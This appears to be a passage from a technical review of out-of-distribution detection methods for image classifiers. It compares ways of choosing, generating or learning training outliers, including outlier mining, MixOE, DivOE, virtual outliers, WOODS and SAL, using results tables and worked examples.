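The strongest evidence that training outliers need not closely match test outliers comes from anomaly detection with a single known class. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) took each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as the known class and used the other 29 as test outliers. The training outliers came from the larger ImageNet with all 1,000 standard classes removed, so they shared no class with the test outliers.

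An ordinary binary classifier, trained from scratch, reached an average AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.916 for the best earlier method, which used no outliers. The classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat 0.916. A few hundred images can't surround anything in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the network must have learned something more general than where those outliers lie.

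Liznerski and colleagues compared this binary classifier with one that accepts only a ball in feature space. The second classifier gives an input with feature vector z the probability exp(−‖z‖²) of belonging to the known class, which falls with distance from the centre in every direction. The binary classifier divides feature space with a flat boundary and treats everything on one side as known. The ball should be safer when the training outliers are few or one-sided, and it was, but the binary classifier matched it once there were about 8 training outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

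They even tried training with a single outlier. An evolutionary search looked for the images that gave the best and worst detection for each of ten ImageNet classes:

| Training outlier | Ball | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Best single image | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| Worst single image | 0.392 | 0.263 |

The search used the test results to choose the image, so a user should not expect to reach 0.793 without luck. The worst result, an AUROC of 0.263, means that the classifier usually ranked the test outliers above the known images, a reversal like the one in the bell-curve example. The worst training outliers often had colours similar to those of the known class.

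The result doesn't extend to every task. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all but one of the classes as known, the detectors needed more outliers. On photographs of manufactured objects, where the outliers are defects, adding more random photographs made almost no difference. Even with the full auxiliary collection, the ball-shaped classifier had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the binary classifier 0.66, compared with about 0.99 for the best specialised method. A detector can learn to tell screws from cats and trucks without learning to notice a scratch on a screw.

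### A nearly perfect reject class for apple leaves

The plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* directly challenges Li and colleagues' conclusion. Its reject class, trained on 1,600 ImageNet-O images, detected outliers from three other datasets almost perfectly. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Method | Uses training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
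| Separate sigmoid for each class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Reject class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning used the same images as the reject class, also marked as outliers, so better information can't explain the difference, even though the study treats the reject class as a rough upper bound. There are several other possible explanations.

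The task is narrow. All five known classes are apple leaves, healthy or diseased, so to reject an outlier the network only has to detect that the picture does not show an apple leaf. This is much like having a single known class, as Liznerski and colleagues did, and much easier than having known classes as different as keyboards and porcupines. Even the nearest outliers in the test were flowers, not leaves. The study had left out the rarer classes and the leaves with several diseases to simplify the classification. A leaf with an unlisted disease would have been a far harder test, and nothing in ImageNet-O prepares a network for it.

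The network also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it probably already had features that respond to cars and flowers. The ordinary classifier provides some evidence for this. Its softmax score was poor on flowers, but the distance from an image's features to those of the five nearest training leaves had an AUROC of 0.81. (The softmax score's AUROC was 0.58 in that analysis but 0.415 in the main results, and the study does not explain the discrepancy.) A reject class could use features that the softmax score left unused.

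Liznerski and colleagues found even larger effects of pretraining with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Without training it further, they compared how well each test image matched "a photo of a [class name]" with how well it matched "a photo of something". This method reached an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10, better than any of their networks trained from scratch. On handwritten digits it reached only 0.590, which rose to 0.960 after fine-tuning with known digits and with letters as outliers.

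But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers that needed only 256 outliers weren't pretrained. Pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. Li and colleagues found that detection jumped suddenly for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet, which contains the classes they used as outliers, while classification accuracy hardly changed.

The training procedures also differed. Outlier exposure fine-tuned the trained leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate, because a high rate made the network give flat predictions for leaves too. The reject-class model was trained from the ImageNet weights instead, with a separate sigmoid for each class. The sigmoids alone, without training outliers, raised the AUROC on flowers from 0.415 to 0.794. Much of the reject class's lead over outlier exposure may therefore have little to do with how the two methods use outliers.

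Energy-based fine-tuning started from the same leaf classifier as outlier exposure but reached 0.952. The difference may come partly from how the two methods score images. As with the blurred animal, outlier exposure gives a leaf a low score whenever its disease is hard to identify, so a threshold low enough to accept 95% of leaves also accepts many flowers.

Finally, differences between the image sources may have helped. The leaves are high-resolution photographs taken in orchards for one project, while both the training and test outliers come from general image collections. Any difference between these sources that a model learned from ImageNet-O would also separate the leaves from cars and flowers. The training procedure randomly blurred and recoloured images, which should weaken such differences but may not remove them. Separating these explanations would require training all the methods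 from the same starting point and testing them on other leaves photographed with the same cameras.

### Which kinds of mismatch matter

Training outliers can often differ in subject from the test outliers without harming detection. For example, training with the Flickr photographs worked almost as well as training with Tiny Images on six other datasets. The boundary a detector learns around the known data must also exclude the test outliers, which is easier when the known classes share something that outliers lack.

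Shen and colleagues' tests of RecOE's parts support this. A version with only the outlier subspace, which scores images by how well they fit the training outliers, accepted 76.6% of the ImageNet test outliers, no better than the softmax baseline. A version with only the in-distribution subspace accepted 38.2%, close to the full method's 36.3%. Poor fit to the known data was therefore a much better sign of a new outlier than resemblance to the training outliers. The outlier subspace became useful only when the network learned both subspaces together.

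A mismatch in how closely the outliers resemble the known classes is more serious. If every training outlier is easy to tell from the known classes, the network can reject them all without learning the finer features needed to detect near outliers. Training on random photographs did little to improve detection of manufacturing defects and made detection of unfamiliar birds worse. More photographs of the same kind are unlikely to help, since the network can already reject them with the features it has.

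The third kind of mismatch is between the auxiliary outliers and the known data. If the two differ in format, a detector can learn to rely on that difference. It can then score well on test outliers that differ from the known data in the same way, but fail on new classes photographed with the usual camera. A deployed system often receives all its inputs through one camera or upload form, so a format difference that helps on a benchmark may be absent in deployment.

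How different an outlier looks to a person does not reliably predict how easy it is to detect. In the plant-disease study, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, and textures were easier than either. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect handwritten digits, although digits look nothing like animals or vehicles. They suggest that digits differ too much from the natural images used as training outliers for training on those images to help.

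## Can better training outliers be chosen or generated?

Most remedies for mismatched training outliers try to supply outliers that are harder to distinguish from the known classes. They select better outliers from a collection, alter existing ones, or generate new ones. Each remedy replaces the assumption that the training outliers resemble the test outliers with a different assumption.

### Picking the hardest outliers

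Most images in a large outlier collection soon contribute almost nothing to a detector's training. If a binary discriminator gives an outlier a probability q of being in-distribution, the derivative of the loss with respect to the discriminator's logit is q. This derivative is 600 times as large for an outlier with q = 0.6 as for one with q = 0.001. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed outlier mining, which ranks the auxiliary outliers by the current network's score and trains on those that look most in-distribution.

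*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) also looks for outliers near the boundary, but accounts for uncertainty about where the boundary is. It keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries, draws one at random in each round, and trains on the outliers closest to it, a method called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling. Random draws can select outliers that a fixed ranking would repeatedly miss.

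Both methods assume that a boundary that excludes the nearest auxiliary outliers also excludes everything beyond them. This is true on a line, where a threshold that rejects 3 also rejects 10. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adapts a proof from *POEM* for two Gaussian clusters and a flat boundary, in which the error guarantee improves as the training outliers approach the boundary. The proof takes the assumption for granted by using a flat boundary. A neural network's boundary can curve back and accept inputs beyond the outliers, as in Vernekar and colleagues' experiment with a thin band of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that extra weight on hard outliers made detection of noise slightly worse, which suggests that the assumption can fail.

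The next table gives the average share of test outliers accepted, as reported in two papers. Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary outliers, and Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used Tiny Images. The papers also used different test sets, so figures are comparable only within a column. The last four rows are methods described later in this section.

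| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 32.8% | 33.2% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 4.7% | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 18.2% | 3.5% | 27.9% | 36.3% |
| Outlier mining | 17.8% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 37.8% |
| POEM | 17.8% | 2.8% | 26.5% | 34.8% |
| MixOE | 13.6% | – | 35.3% | – |
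| DivOE | 11.7% | – | 24.8% | – |
| Worst-case augmentation | – | 2.7% | – | 29.7% |
| VOS (virtual outliers only) | 34.3% | 33.6% | 70.9% | 73.8% |

Selecting outliers helped with Tiny Images. With Tiny ImageNet, it did worse than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and made little difference on CIFAR-100, possibly because Tiny ImageNet has only 100,000 training images to choose from. The choice of loss may explain more of the gap on CIFAR-10 than the choice of outliers does. Zhu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 AUROCs of 0.911 for mining and 0.910 for POEM, nearly the same as for energy-based fine-tuning (0.909) and well below outlier exposure (0.975).

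Selecting training outliers should help most with detecting near outliers, but the evidence for this is weak. When Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 images, POEM, which selects its training outliers, accepted 35.1% of the images, while outlier exposure accepted 29.4%.

Selection also can't find outliers that the collection doesn't contain. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on types of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, holding out some classes of each as near outliers. For auxiliary outliers they used web photographs, after removing 491,000 images related to these subjects. A classifier trained on the hardest remaining photographs caught 20.1% of the unfamiliar birds, compared with 21.4% for outlier exposure and 22.4% for ordinary training. The three methods ranked in the same order on aircraft and cars.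 Without such filtering, choosing the hardest photographs would also favour any pictures of known classes in the collection.

### Mixing known images with outliers

If a collection has nothing near the known classes, blending its images with known ones may fill the gap. MixOE, the method from *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, takes a known image x of class y and an outlier x′ and trains on

λx + (1 − λ)x′, with the target λ × (all probability on y) + (1 − λ) × (equal probabilities).

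It draws λ at random between 0 and 1. For a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, a blend of 60% cat and 40% airplane has a target of 0.733 for cat and 0.133 each for dog and truck. Confidence should then fall gradually from the known images to the outliers. A second version pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of blending them, and sets the target the same way.

This approach instead assumes that difficult outliers lie between the known images and the auxiliary ones, in a region that blended or patched images can reach. A half-transparent airplane over a sparrow looks nothing like another species of sparrow, so for the assumption to hold, the two would have to be similar in the network's features. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the mixed images covered much of the area where the held-out classes fell, while the original web photographs did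 not.

The table gives the percentage of outliers caught when the detector accepts 95% of known images, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. The first figure in each cell is for near outliers (held-out classes), and the second is for far outliers (images from the other three datasets). The MixOE column is for the version with patches.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
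|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 / 71.2 | 20.1 / 98.8 | 29.5 / 99.3 |
| Cars | 56.1 / 87.4 | 52.5 / 99.9 | 68.9 / 99.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 / 88.5 | 31.0 / 93.4 | 40.2 / 93.9 |
| Birds | 22.4 / 68.7 | 21.4 / 98.0 | 26.7 / 91.9 |

MixOE improved detection of near outliers on all four datasets, but it still missed almost three quarters of the unfamiliar birds. Some of the gain depends little on outliers, since mixing known images only with each other also helped, though less. MixOE also raised classification accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points, probably because the mixtures act as extra training data for classes with few photographs.

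The benefit did not carry over to CIFAR-100, a broader task, where MixOE did worse than outlier exposure (first table). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to MixOE being designed for fine-grained classes.

### Moving outliers towards the boundary

DivOE, by Zhu and colleagues, changes the outliers themselves. It repeatedly shifts every pixel of an outlier by a small amount in the direction that increases the outlier loss, while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. This resembles ODIN's pixel shift, but DivOE applies it during training and only to outliers. An altered image of an airplane, for example, still shows an airplane, but the classifier labels it more confidently. The classifier is then trained to give the altered image equal class probabilities.

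DivOE instead assumes that the network's mistakes on altered outliers resemble its mistakes on new ones. It lowered the share of accepted outliers by two to three percentage points on both CIFAR datasets, and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. Altering every outlier in a batch could make detection worse than altering none, which is further evidence that hard outliers can't replace ordinary ones. In the experiments that varied ε, DivOE altered half of the outliers in each batch, and a large ε removed most of the benefit.

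### A guarantee within a limited distance

Wang and colleagues derived a guarantee from the idea of moving outliers. They measure how far apart two outlier distributions are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Turning N(4, 1) into N(2, 1) means moving every point by 2, so the distance is 2. All distributions within a distance ρ of the auxiliary outlier distribution form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. The ball also includes distributions in which a few points move a long way and most don't move.

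The method trains the network to minimize

in-distribution loss + α × (highest average outlier loss of any distribution in the ball).

Searching through all these distributions is impossible, but a duality theorem allows a separate search for each outlier instead. The algorithm moves each outlier to the point where its loss minus γ times the distance moved is highest. It raises γ if the outliers move by more than ρ on average and lowers γ if they move by less. It then trains the network on the moved outliers.

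Let W be the distance between the auxiliary and the test outliers, and let L be the most that the outlier loss can change per unit of distance. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

test loss ≤ B(ρ) + αL × max(W − ρ, 0) + sampling error.

Here the test loss is the in-distribution loss plus α times the loss on test outliers, and B(ρ) is the lowest value of the training objective that any allowed network can achieve with unlimited data. The middle term is zero if the test outliers lie inside the ball; otherwise the bound grows in proportion to their distance beyond ρ. The assumption is now that the test outliers are at most ρ away, or only slightly farther.

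Increasing ρ shrinks the middle term but raises B(ρ), because the network must handle worse distributions. In the bell-curve example, this conflict means that no radius gives a useful guarantee. The auxiliary outliers come from N(4, 1), which is 8 away from N(−4, 1), the group that the detector missed. A ball must have a radius of at least 8 to include that group. But any ball with a radius of 4 or more also includes N(0, 1), the in-distribution, so the network would have to treat known inputs as outliers.

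A detector can still catch outliers that lie outside the ball. Outliers from N(10, 1) are 6 away from the training outliers, yet the original detector catches nearly all of them. It catches fewer from N(2, 1), which is only 2 away. The bound allows for the worst direction in which outliers could differ, and many directions are harmless. For a deep network, L can also be very large. The practical algorithm moves outliers in the network's feature space, which changes during training, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the algorithm.

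Even so, the method had the lowest average in both Tiny Images columns of the first table. Its gains varied greatly between test sets. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the share of house numbers accepted fell from 46.7% with outlier exposure to 19.4% with this method, but the share of Places365 scenes accepted fell only from 54.3% to 49.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the near outliers, the share of outliers accepted fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, and the AUROC barely changed (0.942 to 0.943). Wang and colleagues chose ρ and the other settings using held-out auxiliary images, so these gains don't depend on tuning with the test outliers.

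### Generating images

Generating outliers removes the need to collect them. Lee and colleagues' early method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce images at the edges of the known classes. The generator is trained to make images that resemble the known data and for which the classifier gives the classes similar probabilities.

The assumption is now that the generator covers every side of the known data, but neither goal requires this. Vernekar and colleagues pointed out that a generator can satisfy both goals while producing outliers on only one side. Real outliers also worked much better. When Hendrycks and colleagues added them to the GAN method's training on CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate fell from 37.3% to 11.8%.

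Newer methods generate outliers with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the features of a known image until they cross the classifier's decision boundary, then uses a diffusion model to turn them into a picture. This assumes that features beyond the boundary belong to something new, but a cat's features that cross the boundary between cats and dogs may produce a picture of a dog. Diffusion models are also trained on very large image collections, so they bring in outside information about possible outliers even though the user doesn't collect any outliers.

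### Virtual outliers in feature space

Generating feature vectors takes less computation than generating images. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, samples "virtual outliers" from its low-density edges, and trains the network to separate them from known images by their energy. The method assumes that each class is roughly Gaussian in feature space and that real outliers fall outside these clusters. If the network maps dog images into the cat cluster, as in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, virtual outliers around that cluster will not help it reject the dogs unless training also changes the features.

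In the first table, VOS was no better than the energy score of an ordinary classifier. It was more useful for object detection, where a program has to locate objects in a scene as well as name them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) lists results for a detector of 20 kinds of object, which accepted 56.9% of outliers with the energy score and 47.5% with VOS.

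*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) introduces HamOS, which looks for virtual outliers between the known classes without assuming that the classes are Gaussian. HamOS scales all feature vectors to length one and starts halfway between the centres of two neighbouring classes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then treats the point like a ball rolling over a landscape. It gives the ball a random push, follows it for a few small steps, records where it stops, and repeats. The landscape slopes down towards places far from both classes' examples, so the ball tends to roll away from the known data. HamOS discards any recorded point that looks much more in-distribution than the starting point. One run produces outliers at various distances from the known data, which provides some of the variety that helped in outlier exposure.

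HamOS accepted 10.5% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five sets of mostly far outliers. But much of its advantage over ordinary training comes from a loss borrowed from CIDER, an earlier method that clusters each class's features tightly and uses no outliers. CIDER alone accepted 16.3% and 49.6%, so the virtual outliers seem to lower the rate by about six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. Li and Zhang report a 27% improvement on CIFAR-10, but this is relative to the best earlier method, which accepted 14.4%. The absolute drop is 3.9 percentage points.

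On ImageNet, HamOS accepted 44.6% of outliers and VOS accepted 46.0%. Zhu and colleagues had measured 74.0% for VOS on ImageNet. The two VOS results differ by 28 points, far more than the 1.4 points between HamOS and VOS. Published figures for virtual outliers evidently depend heavily on how each team trains and scores the network.

### One method step by step

The 2026 method of Karzanov and Detyniecki, called GCOS, places virtual outliers in directions where a known class hardly varies. It proceeds as follows:

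1. Set aside some known images for calibration, and compute the features of each class.
2. Find the directions in which each class varies most, until they account for at least 90% of its variance. The remaining directions are the "small" ones.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every calibration image from its class centre, and note the 95th and 99th percentiles.
4. Start at the class centre and move along a small direction, either forwards or backwards. Find the two points where the distance reaches these percentiles, and place the outlier at random between them.
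5. Train the network to give these outliers a higher energy than known images by a margin.

Suppose a class has two features centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The first accounts for 97% of the variance, so the second is the low-variance direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the centre is a²/9 + b²/0.25. If the features are Gaussian, the 95th percentile of this squared distance is 5.99 and the 99th is 9.21. Along the second direction, it reaches these values at b = 1.22 and b = 1.52, so GCOS might place an outlier between them, at (0, 1.4). That outlier has a squared distance of 7.84, while a known image at (5, 0) has only 2.78, despite being much further from the centre in ordinary distance. A method that spread outliers evenly around the centre would not account for this difference.

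The main experiments used 128 features, so the percentiles describe a total over 128 directions, but GCOS has to reach that total along only one of them. With Gaussian features, this takes about 12.5 standard deviations, while known images rarely stray more than 3 in any one direction. These outliers may therefore be less borderline than their percentiles suggest.

The printed formula for step 5 also leaves out the minus sign that appears in the definition of energy, so taken literally it would push the energies the wrong way. The aim given above is the stated one.

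GCOS assumes that real outliers break the patterns that known images follow most closely. HamOS relies on outliers placed between classes, whereas Karzanov and Detyniecki avoid that space and place outliers on the outer sides of the clusters.

GCOS was tested mainly on near outliers. The table shows the share of outliers accepted in the main comparison, followed by the GCOS average over five training runs.

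| Known data | Outliers | Ordinary training | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Intact factory products | Defective ones | 27.7% | 70.8% | 23.1% | 3.1% |
| Diabetic eye disease | Other eye diseases | 81.5% | 80.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% |
| Digits in fixed colours | Digits in swapped colours | 32.5% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |

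In the main comparison, GCOS had the best average AUROC, 0.935, ahead of 0.920 for NCIS, a 2024 method based on a diffusion model. Its mean over five runs was only 0.914, which is low enough to change the conclusion. GCOS remained very good on defective products, but on eye diseases it was about as poor as ordinary training. The test with dogs used only 100 known images, so five of them determine the threshold. The coloured digits belong to known classes, so that test measures how well a method detects covariate shift.

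On CIFAR-10, GCOS did worse than VOS on near outliers, accepting 72.5% of CIFAR-100 images while VOS accepted 49.0%. The two methods were much closer on far outliers. GCOS accepted 50.5% of textures and 41.5% of scenes, and VOS accepted 49.0% and 39.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with four sets of far outliers, GCOS accepted 27.6% on average and VOS 28.4%.

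## Can outliers be learned from unlabelled data collected in use?

A classifier in service receives the very outliers that selected or generated ones are meant to imitate. They arrive without labels, mixed with known inputs. If π is the share of outliers, these wild data have the density

p_wild(x) = (1 − π)p_in(x) + πp_out(x).

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that, with enough data, a detector can learn just as well from this mixture as from labelled outliers.

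### Known inputs against a mixture

Dividing the wild density by the in-distribution density gives

p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + πr(x).

For any π above zero, this rises with the density ratio r(x), so both rank inputs in the same order. A discriminator trained to separate labelled known inputs from wild ones therefore learns the best ranking for telling known inputs from the outliers in the mixture, and training it doesn't require the value of π. Kliger and Fleishman used this result to justify training a reject class on generated images even when some of them look like known ones.

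In the bell-curve example, suppose 10% of wild inputs come from N(4, 1) and the rest from N(0, 1). A perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of known and wild inputs gives these probabilities:

| Input x | Density ratio r(x) | Wild density / in-distribution density | Probability of "wild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.900 | 0.474 |
| 1.645 | 0.24 | 0.924 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 6.36 | 0.864 |
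| 4 | 2,981 | 299 | 0.997 |

The order is right, but the first two probabilities are so close that noise in a limited sample could easily reverse them.

Wild data can even reveal outliers in the middle of the known data. A single outlier there looks ordinary, but many outliers make the wild data denser than the known data in that region. For the outliers packed closely around 0 in the earlier example, r(0) is 10 and the wild density at 0 is 1.9 times the in-distribution density. With enough data, the discriminator would catch as many of these outliers as the best rule can.

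The difficulty is the amount of data. The share of wild inputs that a detector accepts is

(1 − π)(1 − false-alarm rate) + π × miss rate.

If a fraction π = 0.1 of wild inputs are outliers and the false alarm rate is 5%, a detector that catches every outlier accepts 85.5% of wild inputs, and one that misses every outlier accepts 95.5%. An error of one percentage point in the accepted share therefore becomes an error of ten points in the estimated miss rate. Blanchard and colleagues' error bound contains the same factor, 1/π. With 10,000 wild inputs, chance typically shifts the accepted share by about 0.35 points, which shifts the estimated miss rate by 3.5 points. If only 1% of the same number of inputs are outliers, the typical error in the miss rate is about 24 points.

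### How many of the inputs are outliers?

A threshold based on costs requires knowing π, which wild data alone do not determine. A mixture with 10% outliers from N(4, 1) is identical to one with 20% outliers from a distribution that is half N(4, 1) and half N(0, 1). Blanchard and colleagues therefore take the smallest π consistent with the data. This is the true share of outliers if the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the in-distribution, which here means that r(x) gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. The lowest ratio of wild to known density is then 1 − π, or 0.9 in the table.

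Any detector gives a lower bound on π:

π ≥ 1 − (share of wild inputs accepted) / (share of known inputs accepted).

If a detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 86% of wild ones, at least about 9.5% of wild inputs are outliers, apart from sampling error. For continuous data, there is no useful upper bound on the share of outliers without further assumptions, because some may be too similar to known inputs for a finite sample to reveal them. Wild data can therefore give strong evidence that outliers are present, but it cannot show that there are none.

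When π is zero, the known and wild data have the same distribution, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues therefore add a small share of uniformly distributed points to the wild data. If there are no real outliers, the detector learns a threshold on the known density. The share of artificial points has to shrink as the sample grows, so that any real outliers eventually outweigh them, but slowly enough that the detector can still learn from the artificial points when π is zero. This fallback again assumes that outliers are uniformly distributed, though another assumed distribution could be used instead.

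### WOODS: training with two limits

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, turned this idea into a training method for neural networks called WOODS. It minimizes the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts, subject to two limits:

- The detector may reject at most 5% of labelled known inputs.
- The classification loss on labelled inputs may be at most twice that of the original classifier.

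Without the limit on false alarms, the best solution would be to reject every input. The limit on classification loss keeps the network from losing the features that separate the known classes.

The detector rejects an input when its energy is above zero. Because counts of accepted inputs have no useful gradient, training replaces them with a smooth function of the energy. If a limit is exceeded by u, the training loss increases by au + bu²/2. After each pass through the data, the algorithm adjusts a according to u and increases b if u is still above 0.05. The penalties adapt during training, whereas outlier exposure uses a fixed weight.

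Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labelled data and mixed the other half with outliers to make wild data with π = 0.1. The table shows the share of test outliers accepted.

| Test outliers | Energy score, no outliers | WOODS, wild outliers from the test dataset | WOODS, wild outliers from Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
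| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |

Wild data help most when future outliers resemble those already collected. When they don't, WOODS still improves on the energy score but loses most of its advantage. The results in the third column also come from a separate network for each kind of outlier, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known examples of the wild outliers for validation. An operator with only unlabelled data would have to label some of them to do the same.

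In the matched setting, WOODS accepted an average of 11.5% of test outliers, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure and 19.7% for energy-based fine-tuning, which were trained on the same wild data as if all of it were outliers. The advantage of WOODS depends on the wild data containing known inputs. With Tiny Images as both the wild and the test outliers, WOODS accepted 62.5% and outlier exposure 75.3% when π was 0.05. When the wild data contained only outliers, outlier exposure did slightly better, accepting 44.3% compared with 45.6% for WOODS.

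A variant of WOODS that uses a separate small network as its detector lowered the matched average to 7.8%. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect it to do worse on new kinds of outlier because, unlike the energy score, it can't detect some outliers without any outlier training.

### SAL: filtering first, then training

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead pick out likely outliers before training the detector. Their method, SAL, has these steps:

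1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. For each labelled input, compute the gradient of the loss, which describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit that input better. The average is the reference gradient.
3. Compute a gradient for each wild input, treating the classifier's predicted label as correct, and subtract the reference gradient.
4. Find the direction along which these differences are largest overall, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This is the top singular vector.
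5. Score each wild input by its squared projection onto that direction.
6. Set a threshold that, for example, 95% of labelled inputs fall below. Wild inputs above it are candidate outliers.
7. Train a binary discriminator on the labelled inputs and the candidates, together with the classifier.

Suppose the differences for three known inputs are (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and the difference for an outlier is (2, 1). The outlier dominates the sum, so the top direction is close to the outlier's direction. The outlier scores about 5, and the known inputs all score below about 0.01.

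Many candidates may still be known inputs. Suppose the filter finds 80% of outliers and wrongly selects 5% of known inputs. If 10,000 wild inputs include 1,000 outliers, the candidates will be 800 outliers and about 450 known inputs. If they include only 100 outliers, the candidates will be 80 outliers and about 495 known inputs. These known inputs are not a random sample, because the filter selects the ones with unusual gradients. The discriminator may therefore learn to reject other known inputs like them.

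The filter can also miss outliers that the classifier labels confidently. If the classifier gives an airplane a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the gradients at the two logits are only −0.05 and 0.05, because SAL treats "cat" as the correct label. For a blurred animal with a top probability of 0.55, they are −0.45 and 0.45. The full gradient also depends on the network's features, so these values alone don't determine which input scores higher.

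Du and colleagues prove bounds on the share of outliers that the filter misses and the share of known inputs that it selects. They assume that the loss changes smoothly with the network's weights and that the average gradient on wild data differs enough from the average on known data. Let ζ be a lower limit on this difference, β a measure of how quickly the gradient can change, and R the lowest achievable loss on known data. The condition is

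ζ² > 8βR.

With enough data, the filter's error rates then fall to a small amount proportional to R. Under further conditions, the detector's error approaches that of the best detector the network can represent. The condition on ζ² becomes harder to meet as outliers become rarer, because outliers shift the average gradient of the mixture in proportion to their share. If π falls to a tenth of its value, ζ² falls to about a hundredth.

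Du and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-100, SAL accepted 1.88% of outliers on average, compared with 7.80% for WOODS. The WOODS figure matches the result for its variant with a separate detector, tested on the same kinds of outlier as in its wild data, so the comparison covers the favourable case. Du (2025) extends the approach to unlabelled text from language models in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, using a score to identify which outputs are probably hallucinations and then training a truthfulness classifier on the scored outputs.

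### Known classes in an outlier collection

Auxiliary outliers from the web may include examples of known classes. This contamination doesn't change the best ranking of inputs, but in practice it can make outlier exposure perform worse than training without outliers.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, attribute the harm to the logarithm in the outlier loss. A classifier is usually confident about a known image, so most classes have probabilities near zero and very large values of −log p. The loss therefore tends to be higher for known images than for real outliers. They replace the logarithm with the first t terms of its Taylor series:

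−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

(Their printed formula has n! where this series has n. With n!, increasing t from 30 to 300 would make practically no difference, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Stopping the series early weakens the influence of very small probabilities. For example, if a ten-class network gives a cat in the outlier collection a 0.999 probability of "cat" and divides the rest evenly, the derivative of the outlier loss with respect to the cat logit is 0.899 with the logarithm and 0.003 with 30 terms of the series. For an outlier whose top probability is 0.5, the derivative falls only from 0.40 to 0.32. The network can therefore still learn from outliers it classifies with less confidence while mostly ignoring images it classifies with high confidence.

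This assumes that confident images in the collection belong to known classes. An airplane that the network confidently classifies as a cat would have just as little influence. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect this is why their loss combined poorly with DivOE, which is designed to produce hard outliers.

The table shows the average share of test outliers accepted. The auxiliary outliers came from Tiny Images, and π is their share of the collection.

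| Known classes and π | No outlier training | Outlier exposure | WOODS | Taylor outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 33.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 33.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.05 | 74.7% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 74.7% | 57.8% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 74.7% | 50.1% | 47.8% | 41.5% |

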